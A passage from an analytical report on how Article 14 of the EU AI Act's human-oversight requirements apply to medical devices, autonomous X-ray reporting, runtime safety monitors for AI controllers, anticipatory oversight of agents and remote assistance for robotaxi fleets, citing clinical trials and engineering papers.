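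Patients with an implanted defibrillator usually have no button to stop a shock. The device detects the rhythm, charges and delivers the shock within seconds, often after the patient has lost consciousness. Hospital staff can suspend shocks by placing a strong magnet over the device. In most models, this stops the device from treating fast rhythms until the magnet is removed, but it still works as a pacemaker. Surgeons may need this because electrical cutting tools produce interference that the device can mistake for fibrillation. Somebody then has to watch the heart trace and keep an external defibrillator within reach.

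For a longer suspension, a clinician switches the function off with a device programmer. Patients may want this near the end of life, but somebody has to raise the subject. *Management of Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators in End-of-Life Care* (Goldstein, Lampert and colleagues, 2004) reports interviews with relatives of 100 patients who had died with an implanted defibrillator. Only 27 recalled a discussion about switching it off, and eight said the patient had received shocks in the last minutes of life.

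Some fast heart rhythms do not need treatment within seconds. In *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming an implanted defibrillator. Before treating a heart rate of 170 to 199 beats a minute, the device waited 2.5 seconds in the group with conventional settings and 60 seconds in a group with longer delays. Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of the conventional group received an inappropriate treatment, compared with 5% of the group with longer delays, and there was no sign that the longer delays increased deaths. How long the device can wait depends on the rhythm, and a doctor has to set the delay when programming it.

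Many defibrillators are probably not AI systems under the Act. Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, and conventional defibrillators compare the rate, regularity and shape of the signal with criteria that engineers chose. A defibrillator with a classifier trained on recorded heart traces would be a high-risk AI system.

The manufacturer of an automated external defibrillator could meet points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4), on monitoring the device and interpreting its output, with a readiness light and voice prompts that anyone can follow. Point (b), on automation bias, offers little because a rescuer has no other assessment to compare with the device's. The shock button would satisfy point (d), on overriding the device, and the off switch would satisfy point (e), on stopping it. In an implanted device, the power to override and the power to stop would both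 have to come from the magnet and the programmer, which clinicians normally hold.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can cause a dangerous build-up of acids within hours, and too much can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. An automated delivery system works in a loop:

1. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes.
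2. An algorithm predicts where the level is heading.
3. A pump gives more background insulin, gives less or pauses.
4. The next reading shows the effect, and the calculation starts again.

Most automated insulin delivery systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still has to enter meals. The insulin in these pumps takes about an hour to reach its full effect, so the system cannot respond fast enough to a large meal by itself. Depending on the model, the user can change the glucose target within limits, turn on an exercise mode, take an extra dose, suspend the pump, or leave automatic mode and return to a preset insulin rate.

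*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to closed-loop insulin delivery or to a pump and sensor without closed-loop control. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and remained at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

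The Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022) tested a system that gives the user far less control. In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, 219 people used this system or continued their usual care for 13 weeks. Users entered their body weight and described meals roughly, for instance as larger than usual, and the system determined all doses. It also increased time in range by about 11 percentage points. Severe episodes of low glucose were somewhat more frequent than with usual care, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two trials had different participants and comparison groups, but nothing in their results suggests that users need detailed control to get the benefit.

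An insulin pump user normally has more time than a rescuer with a defibrillator. If glucose is at 126 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it takes 28 minutes to reach 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, and 36 minutes to reach 54, which is dangerous. Stopping the pump helps only slowly because the insulin already under the skin keeps working. Eating sugar works much faster, but a pump cannot supply sugar.

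The user can also make mistakes that the loop cannot correct. Suppose a user who needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate announces 60 grams but eats only 30. The pump has then given three units too many. If the background rate is one unit an hour, the pump would have to pause it for three hours to hold back the same amount.

IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for closed-loop controllers that measure a variable in the patient's body and adjust a treatment to keep that variable near a target. It sets requirements for how a manufacturer develops the controller but does not prescribe clinical limits such as a maximum dose of insulin. The manufacturer has to specify how the controller should respond, consider disturbances such as a lost sensor signal, validate the result, and plan a fallback mode for when closed-loop control cannot continue. For an insulin system,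 the fallback is typically the preset background rate, because stopping the pump would endanger the patient, as stopping the ventilator would.

It is unclear whether automated insulin delivery systems count as AI systems under the Act. Some controllers apply equations that engineers wrote, which suggests that the exclusion in Recital 12 covers them. But they also predict glucose and derive doses from the prediction, and some adjust to the user's past insulin needs, which looks more like inference. A controller with a trained neural network would clearly be an AI system. Manufacturers of other controllers would benefit from an explicit answer, because Article 14 applies only if their controllers are AI systems.

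If Article 14 applies, existing designs already come close to meeting most of its requirements. The display of glucose, trend and recent doses supports points (a) and (c). Users can take an extra dose or change the target, which gives them much of the power described in point (d). Returning to the preset rate fits point (e) better than suspending the pump does. Point (b) is harder to meet, because users choose these systems partly to think about diabetes less.

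The display is of little help to the user when the sensor is faulty. Abbott warned in November 2025 that some of its glucose sensors could give falsely low readings over long periods, and said it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected. A falsely low reading makes a closed-loop insulin system withhold insulin, and this looks correct to the user because the screen shows the same reading. The user can discover the error only from independent evidence, such as a finger-prick test or symptoms that do not match the reading.

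### The patient as overseer

A patient who uses a pump at home is often the only person who could override it, but has no formal role under the AI Act because private use does not make someone a deployer. The patient is still a "user" under device law, a term that includes lay people, and the MDCG warns against equating users with deployers.

When a patient uses a device at home without a deployer, much of the Act's oversight regime does not apply. Nobody there has the duties of Article 26, such as appointing a competent overseer or suspending use of a dangerous system. The provider must still design the device for effective oversight, and since it cannot leave any of the measures to a deployer, it has to build in everything the patient needs.

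Who counts as the deployer depends on the setting. If a nursing home's staff manage a resident's pump, the home is probably the deployer. A diabetes clinic that adjusts settings and reviews data every three months might also be one, but it cannot intervene during the night. A shopping centre that provides a public defibrillator may be a deployer too, although the person who uses it could be a customer the centre has never trained.

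The Medical Device Regulation partly fills the gap. It requires devices for lay people to suit the skills and means available to them. Where appropriate, these devices must include a way for the user to check that they will work as intended and, where applicable, a warning if they have not given a valid result. These rules protect patients better than a duty to appoint an overseer would, because they do not depend on an organisation to appoint one.

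Patients may sleep through a device's alarms. In *Response to Nocturnal Alarms Using a Real-Time Glucose Sensor*, Buckingham, Block and colleagues (2005) observed 20 children and teenagers with diabetes overnight. The participants woke to only 29% of individual alarms. Because the alarms repeated, they woke during 66% of the episodes, but they slept through the other 34%. The sensor was an early model, but the result also depends on how people sleep, which has not changed.

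A better arrangement is to let the pump act if the patient does not. In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested this with 247 people. When glucose fell to a set threshold, the pump automatically stopped insulin for up to two hours unless the patient restarted it. Over three months, a measure combining the depth and duration of low glucose at night was 37.5% lower than with a pump that lacked this function. There were four severe episodes of low glucose in the control group and none in the group whose pumps had the function.

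### Software that reports normal chest X-rays

Most AI that reads medical images gives its findings to a radiologist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which can issue a final report without a radiologist. It does so only for chest X-rays that it classifies, with high confidence, as showing no abnormality, and radiologists report the rest. ChestLink uses deep learning, so it is an AI system under the Act, and it is high-risk because it is a class IIb device.

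ChestLink does not perform a safety function as a defibrillator does, and nobody is harmed if a normal report arrives an hour later. The danger is that it calls an abnormal X-ray normal and no person looks again. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. They took X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals and used the judgement of three chest radiologists as the reference:

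| | ChestLink | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays recognised as abnormal | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Critical abnormalities recognised as abnormal | 99.8% | 93.5% |

The software achieved this by clearing only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, about 8% of all X-rays in the study. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, one of them critical. Of the 130 X-rays that would have been automatically reported as normal, one in 13 was abnormal, a much less impressive figure than 99.1%. Most of the ten abnormalities were not urgent. The proportion should be lower in a healthier population, because many X-rays in this hospital sample were abnormal.

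Clearing more X-rays carries a higher risk. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner and colleagues (2024) tested another commercial tool on 1,961 patients. Even when they set it to miss as many abnormal X-rays as radiologists' reports did, its errors were more serious. It missed critical findings in 2.2% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports.

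Oxipit describes introducing such software in steps, in which a hospital first compares the software's output with past reports, then has radiologists check its new reports, and only afterwards lets it report alone. People can still check samples of its reports after that. A hospital may be unable to remove the person completely, because European radiation protection law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each exposure, including the evaluation of the result. National rules determine whether an automatic report can form part of that evaluation.

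The Article 14 abilities are much easier to provide for this device than for the other two. Audits of past X-rays support points (a) and (c). A radiologist can reject a report or issue a corrected one under point (d). Under point (e), the department can switch off automatic reporting and send every X-ray back to the ordinary queue, which is a safe state as long as the department has enough radiologists. Point (b) is again difficult, because a person who checks hundreds of correct normal reports has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

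### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found this problem in breast screening. They gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms with software that marked suspicious areas, and later gave 19 others the same images without it. Their paper, *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*, reports that the readers with software found fewer cancers, especially among those the software had failed to mark. The researchers had deliberately included many such failures.

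A later experiment showed that experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were both right in about 80% of cases. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right in 20% of cases and very experienced ones in 46%.

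More recent studies tested doctors who knew about the problem or worked under pressure. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to assess its output critically. All the doctors could consult a language model's advice on six cases. The group that received correct advice throughout scored 84.9%, while the group that received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

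Point (b) of Article 14(4) requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), guidance from a German engineering association, goes further and lists "prevention of automation bias" as the aim. The result from Pakistan suggests that training alone would not prevent the bias. But the study had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced it.

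In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) found a smaller bias among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong AI advice made them abandon an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent but seemed to make them larger. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall.

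Overseers may also lose the skill they need, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

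Some evidence also favours human review. In the heart-sound experiment, people did far better than the AI once it had failed completely. The best evidence from routine care is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025). It covers 463,094 women in Germany. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used AI. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

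In that study, radiologists still read the many examinations that the software marked as normal. They sent 8,032 of these for further discussion, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 400 discussions. Automatically reporting the examinations as normal would have missed or delayed those diagnoses. The software also warned radiologists when they had dismissed an examination it had rated highly suspicious, and these warnings led to 204 diagnoses.

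Bias probably causes harm less often in ordinary practice than in the experiments, which contain far more AI errors. But people may be more likely to miss any single error in practice, because they search less carefully for things they rarely find. A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch errors should have them read a sample of X-rays without seeing the software's result. They then judge those X-rays independently, although committing to an answer first did not help overall in the heart-sound experiment.

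### Where an override in the moment reduces risk

The case for human oversight is strongest for insulin delivery. The user often has tens of minutes to act and knows things the sensor cannot measure, such as an unfinished meal or a planned run. Overriding the system because of such information reduces risk, but taking an extra dose out of impatience with a high reading can increase it. Users cannot intervene while asleep, so the pump has to be safe without their oversight.

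A rescuer who overrules a defibrillator's diagnosis will usually do harm, because the rescuer has no better information and a wrongly withheld shock can be fatal. Overriding helps in narrower cases, where the person has evidence that the device lacks. A rescuer can delay a shock while somebody is touching the patient, a conscious patient wearing a defibrillator vest can postpone one, and a clinician can place a magnet over an implanted device that is misreading interference. Under the override formula, this evidence raises the chance of cancelling a false activation without raising the chance of cancelling a true one.

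Reviewing normal X-ray reports before release also reduces risk, though probably by only a little. If radiologists had read the 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared in the Danish study and recognised abnormalities at their usual rate of 72%, they would have found about seven of the ten abnormal X-rays it missed. The actual number would probably be lower, because an abnormality missed by software that clears so few X-rays is likely to be subtle. They would also have had less time for the other 1,399 X-rays, which included all but one of the critical cases. Normal reports are rarely urgent, so there is time to review them, unlike during a cardiac arrest, and a hospital can choose to check every report or only a sample.

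## Oversight in advance through design limits

Nobody can veto a shock from an implanted defibrillator while the patient is unconscious, but a doctor decides beforehand how long the device waits before treating a fast heart rate. In the trial by Moss and colleagues, longer waiting times made inappropriate treatments much rarer, even though doctors did not overrule any individual treatment.

Advance oversight applies the same idea to AI systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene. People oversee such a system by setting the limits within which it may act, checking how it performs, and revising the limits when it performs badly. Supporters have to show how this differs from ordinary engineering and whether it satisfies Article 14.

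### Correcting a system before it acts

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by its causal role. A person in the loop is a necessary cause of the output, while a person on the loop can redirect a process that runs without them. For example, a person is in the loop if the system waits for their approval, but on the loop if it goes ahead unless they object within ten seconds.

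Baum and Laux treat oversight as a task for someone on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their scheme and adds that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight.

A person on the loop can correct a system at different times:

- Synchronous correction happens while the system runs, before the output takes effect.
- Asynchronous correction follows a later review, such as a weekly audit, and changes future behaviour.
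- Anticipatory correction sets constraints before the system acts.

Only synchronous correction can change an individual action. Anticipatory correction changes which actions the system can take.

Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The braking happens too fast for anyone to correct it. But a person who is allowed to adjust the braking system's sensitivity or trigger distance, perhaps within a range set by law, influences every later emergency stop.

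That influence can be large. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 9 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the system triggers when a collision is one second away, the car stops about 40 cm short of the pedestrian. If it triggers at 0.8 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. But triggering earlier also makes the car brake for more people who were going to stop at the kerb. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and only better sensing or prediction reduces both.

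Every design choice constrains what a system does later, so Baum and Laux need a way to tell anticipatory correction from design. They give three conditions, all of which must hold:

- It targets a live system, during the period in which the provider keeps it in operation.
- It concerns a specific deployment, not the system's behaviour in general.
- People can inspect how the system behaves and revise the constraints.

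They consider the possibility of revision the most important of the three conditions. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design. Boeing changed MCAS after the two crashes in response to experience in service, but the changes applied to every aircraft of the type, so they also count as design by this test. A doctor who programs a defibrillator for one patient and can change the settings at the next check-up meets all three conditions.

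Baum and Laux use "overseer" only for somebody who is systematically prepared for the role, can knowingly follow what the system does and can step in when needed, with the aim of making the AI substantially less risky. Influencing the system in advance is not enough. A driver who selects "late braking" in a menu because the early warnings are irritating has no such preparation and does not monitor the system. A bus company's safety engineer who studies the braking records every week and is allowed to change the threshold comes much closer to being an overseer. The definition does not specify how soon after an event monitoring must happen, so it is arguable whether a weekly review is enough.

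### Limits, thresholds and a second controller

Engineers can give an advance overseer several things to adjust:

- Operating limits restrict where, when and how fast the system may act.
- Trigger thresholds determine how much evidence it needs before it acts.
- An independent monitor takes control away from the AI near an unsafe state and gives it to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.
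- Withdrawal conditions take the system out of service, for instance after three unexplained stops in an hour.

The arrangement with a monitor and a second, safe controller is called the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat the neural network as untrustworthy and do not try to verify it. They run the monitor and the safe controller in an isolated part of the same computer, so that a crash or cyberattack affecting the network's software should not disable them. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover, the safe controller helped prevent failures caused by the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of such a safety layer as limiting the AI's authority to situations where the conditions for safe operation still hold.

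Suppose a driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse at up to 3 m/s. A neural network steers it and chooses its speed. A laser scanner that the network does not use measures the distance to whatever is ahead. The safe controller can only brake in a straight line. For simplicity, the obstacle is something stationary, such as a worker kneeling to pick up a box.

1. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates how much room the vehicle would need to stop. Checking and applying the brakes take up to 0.3 seconds, and the provider adds a margin of 0.5 m:

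   room needed = speed × 0.3 + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + 0.5

2. On a dry floor the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s². At 3 m/s it needs 0.9 + 2.25 + 0.5 = 3.65 m.
3. If the scanner measures less than that, the monitor disconnects the network and the safe controller stops the vehicle. No person takes part.
4. The network regains control only after the way has been clear for two seconds. Without this delay, control could alternate rapidly between the two controllers and make the vehicle unstable.
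5. After three such stops in an hour, the vehicle parks and stays out of service until somebody has checked it.

In winter, lorries bring rainwater in at the loading doors, and braking deceleration there falls to 1.2 m/s². At 3 m/s the vehicle needs 5.15 m, but the monitor still does not act until only 3.65 m remain. The vehicle would hit the kneeling worker at about 1.5 m/s.

The warehouse's safety officer can discover this before anybody is hurt. At 1.5 m/s, vehicles near the doors still stop in time, but about 12 cm from the obstacle instead of 50 cm. The officer notices the short distances in the records and changes the braking figure for that area to 1.2 m/s². The provider tested braking at 2 m/s² and allows any figure up to that, so the officer can make the vehicle more cautious than the provider's risk assessment requires, but not less.

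With the new setting, the monitor will interrupt the network more often in a crowded loading area. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to reduce unnecessary fallbacks by passing information from the safe controller to the complex one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) explains that how freely the AI can act depends on how precisely engineers can calculate the states from which the safe controller can recover. A rough calculation has to be cautious, so the monitor intervenes when it does not need to. If it does so every few minutes, staff have a reason to bypass it.

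Engineers also hope to base the whole safety argument on the monitor, so that a provider can retrain the network without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that make this possible. The safety officer should therefore not assume that the old limits still hold after the provider updates the network.

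People's interventions can show where a limit is wrong. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes lorry drivers whose brake assistant brakes when cars join the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and then restores it. If drivers press the button at every slip road, somebody should change the settings permanently.

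Herrmann suggests that the assistant could switch itself off at slip roads and warn the driver that it has done so. This would remove the protection where traffic merges, so triggering later there might be safer than not triggering at all.

### The case under Article 14

Supporters' best starting point is Article 14(3), which requires oversight measures to suit a system's risks, autonomy and context, and lets the provider build them in. A monitor with adjustable limits is a built-in measure suited to a system that acts quickly and on its own. It also serves paragraph 2's aim of reducing risk, since a limit that takes effect within a tenth of a second reduces risk more than a human veto that comes too late.

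Recital 73 and the Commission's 2020 White Paper also support treating design limits as a form of oversight, since both mention operational constraints. But the recital expects the system to be responsive to the human operator as well, so it better supports treating limits as part of oversight than as all of it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for oversight in advance. It covers AI agents that would lose their purpose if a person had to approve each action, such as one that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. The researcher instead specifies in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. After each period of work, the researcher inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.

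Baum and colleagues set three technical requirements for this and connect them to the abilities in paragraph 4:

| Requirement | Ability in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|
| People can compare the agent's behaviour with the instructions | (a) Understand and monitor |
| The instructions preserve the reasons behind them | (c) Interpret the output |
| Revisions take effect reliably and soon, and set conditions trigger a handover to a person | (d) Override and (e) intervene or stop |

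Point (b), on automation bias, is missing from their comparison, although people who read routine reports are prone to it too.

Emergency braking fits this scheme less well than an office agent does, because the agent can pause to ask the researcher about a difficult message, while there is no time to ask anyone about a pedestrian one second away. Baum and colleagues present advance oversight as a complement to intervention, so their argument gives little support to a provider who wants to offer adjustable limits but no way to take the system out of service.

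### Objections from the text of the Act

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", which seems to exclude anything decided beforehand. This objection holds for limits that a provider fixes before sale and nobody revisits, but it is much weaker when the warehouse's safety officer changes a limit on vehicles that have been working for months. The provider has to build in a way to adjust the limit before sale, but the officer uses it while the vehicles are in service.

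Paragraph 4 is harder to satisfy because it describes people who can override an output "in any particular situation" and intervene in the system or stop it. Baum and Laux accept that anticipatory correction cannot change an individual decision. Supporters of oversight through design limits can reply that these abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that a human veto during an emergency stop would be neither appropriate nor proportionate.

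Under point (d), people can also decide ahead of time not to use the system. If the safety officer finds ice at the loading doors, they can keep the vehicles away from that area for the morning. The officer can also take a vehicle out of service between trips, which is the kind of stop point (e) describes. Advance limits can therefore replace a veto over each action, but they are a poor substitute for the power to withdraw the system. The final European standard may settle more of these questions, since its draft has a clause on technically infeasible intervention.

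A third objection is that Article 14 would add nothing to Article 9 if design counted as oversight. Article 9 already requires providers to reduce risks through design and to keep reviewing those risks throughout the system's life. Baum and Laux use the possibility of revision to distinguish oversight from design, but this does not distinguish oversight from the risk management that Article 9 requires.

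A better distinction is who can revise the limit. Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that gives the people assigned to oversee it the listed abilities. When the provider's engineers change a threshold for every customer, they are managing risk under Article 9. For Article 14, someone assigned to oversight has to know what the threshold is, see its effects and be able to change it. Under this distinction, providers could not satisfy Article 14 just by renaming their existing risk management.

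Deployers who use this power could take on the legal duties of a provider. Under Article 25, those duties apply to a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system, and Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether setting an agent's instructions could count as such a modification. The risk should be small for changes within a range the provider has planned for, because under Article 3 a modification is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.

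### Situations nobody foresaw

No one can write a limit for a situation they have not imagined. A monitor partly avoids this problem because it can work without identifying what went wrong with the AI. The warehouse vehicle brakes for the kneeling worker whether the network misread the scene, received corrupted data or stopped running.

But the monitor protects only against dangers that somebody thought to measure. A scanner at knee height will not detect a beam sticking out from a shelf at head height. In the Cruise crash, the software had no effective rule to keep the car still while a person was trapped underneath.

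A human overseer usually could not help either if the harm occurs within a second. The objection is stronger for new problems that develop over minutes, such as repeated false trips in an electricity grid, so limits should not replace people in those cases. A provider can set conditions that alert a person, for example when the system's inputs no longer resemble those in its tests.

### Meaningful human control

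Philosophers have considered similar questions in the debate about autonomous weapons. The principle of meaningful human control is that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that involving a person does not guarantee effective control if the system acts far faster than a person can.

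Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would be too.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

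Neither condition requires a person to be nearby or to act at the last moment. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, on this account, control depends less on a causal link than on how well the system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even if nobody can interrupt it, and a stop button does not guarantee such control.

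Good test results do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An emergency brake that learned to recognise pedestrians by the zebra crossing beneath them could pass every test at a crossing and fail elsewhere. If engineers cannot correct such a weakness, they can restrict where the system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot safely interact with cyclists and pedestrians.

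Tracing can fail even when nobody is careless. In one of their military examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The warehouse would have the same gap if the programmers knew that the monitor was set for a dry floor but the safety officer had never heard of the setting.

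Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss collision avoidance in aircraft. A pilot who will have to rely on such a system in a split second should check beforehand, or have others check, that it will let the pilot do what the situation demands. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. Responsibility for an accident may then lie with a pilot who failed to check, or with the engineers and inspectors on whom the pilot reasonably relied.

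Holding someone responsible for limits they set in advance is fairer than asking why an overseer did not react within a second, which is Fink's concern about Article 14. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets the limits should have to account for any harm within the scope of their role, even if they did nothing wrong, but should be blamed only if they can neither justify nor excuse what they did. The safety officer would have to explain the braking figure after a collision, but would have had weeks to choose it.

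The concept of meaningful human control cannot settle what Article 14 requires, because the article does not use the term and legal scholars still disagree about what the term means. A system can also meet the conditions for meaningful human control while following the reasons of somebody who wants to do harm.

### What an advance overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish real-time oversight from two other layers. In the systemic layer, people review many cases and then recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. Oversight through limits set in advance depends on the systemic layer, because people need to know how a limit has worked before they can revise it sensibly.

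Their account of automated insulin delivery, in which clinicians adjust the settings after reviewing the records, shows both the value and the danger of this. A wrong setting can lead to chronic over- or underdosing because it affects every dose until somebody corrects it, whereas a mistaken override affects only one. Changes to limits therefore warrant a second opinion or a trial on past data, and there is usually time for both.

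Gaube and colleagues also require that overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and that the intervention is practicable in effort, cost and time. Advance oversight removes most of the time pressure but not the pressure to keep production going. A safety officer who tightens the vehicles' limits in December will get complaints about late deliveries, so they need the authority to do it without the production manager's consent.

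Written limits and regular reviews may also create an illusion of control, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. The warehouse could hold a review every month, file the minutes and never notice the shrinking stopping distances. An auditor could test for this by giving the officer old records that contain the wet-floor problem and seeing whether the officer finds it and chooses a suitable setting. Unlike a test of real-time intervention, this needs no simulator and puts nobody at risk.

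Baum and colleagues would postpone deploying a high-risk AI agent if people cannot specify its limits, inspect its behaviour and revise the limits. They leave open whether deploying it anyway would breach Article 14. Postponing an agent that answers messages is mostly an inconvenience, but postponing a better emergency brake could lead to deaths. An AI brake should be compared with the best available alternative, perhaps a conventional brake with fixed thresholds that engineers can verify. The case for waiting is strong if the AI brake is only slightly better, and much weaker if good evidence shows that it would prevent many more deaths.

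## Oversight of a whole fleet

A warehouse safety officer with five vehicles might wait decades to see a fault that occurs once in a million kilometres, but a manufacturer with thousands of these vehicles in service could see it every week. Fleet oversight uses this advantage by having people supervise many deployed units together and act on what they learn from all of them.

The term covers three activities that work at different speeds:

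| Activity | Who does it | Time needed | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Staff who help or stop single units | Seconds to minutes | A stopped car blocks an ambulance |
| Data analysis | Analysts who compare records from many units | Days | A near miss in one unit becomes an injury in another |
| Suspension, update or recall | The maker or an authority | Hours for a suspension, weeks for a tested fix | A known fault harms more people |

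None of them is fast enough to prevent a collision one second away. Most of the evidence comes from robotaxis in the United States and China, where single companies run large fleets to which the AI Act does not apply.

### What remote staff can do

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. All seven described much the same arrangement, in which the vehicle requests help, a person answers, and the vehicle decides whether it can safely follow the answer. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers, who might tell a human driver about an unusual road closure.

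When a Motional car meets a blocked pick-up area, it stops and sends a proposed plan to Motional's staff. They approve it or suggest another path, such as two consecutive lane changes, and the car checks its surroundings again before it moves. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its cars send staff requests that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. Waymo's cars remain in control while they wait, and they usually resolve the question before anybody answers.

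The companies differ more on whether staff can move a vehicle themselves. The delay figures cover only a signal's one-way travel time, and most come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle? | Where staff work | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
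| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 16 km/h | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 3 km/h | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 |

Waymo had used its creeping function only in training. Tesla's arrangement would probably be unlawful under the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, which bar remote operators from driving.

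The Senate office treats signal delay as a serious risk, but human response time matters more. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds and about 140 metres in ten seconds. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", so its staff could not prevent a collision even with no signal delay.

For this reason the companies design their vehicles to cope without a reply. An Aurora truck that gets none should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's staff can also direct a car to stop safely in limited circumstances, for example at an emergency scene.

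A remote worker's wrong answer can still be dangerous. The Senate office reports that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car's own check on the advice did not prevent the mistake. The NTSB investigated the case.

Remote assistance also misses errors that the vehicle does not recognise, because Waymo's staff do not watch the cars continuously and a car that makes an error without registering uncertainty will not request their help. After detecting a collision, a Waymo car alerts staff in about 100 milliseconds but is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. Avoiding a repeat of the Cruise crash therefore depends on the car's own sensors and software.

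### How many vehicles one person can support

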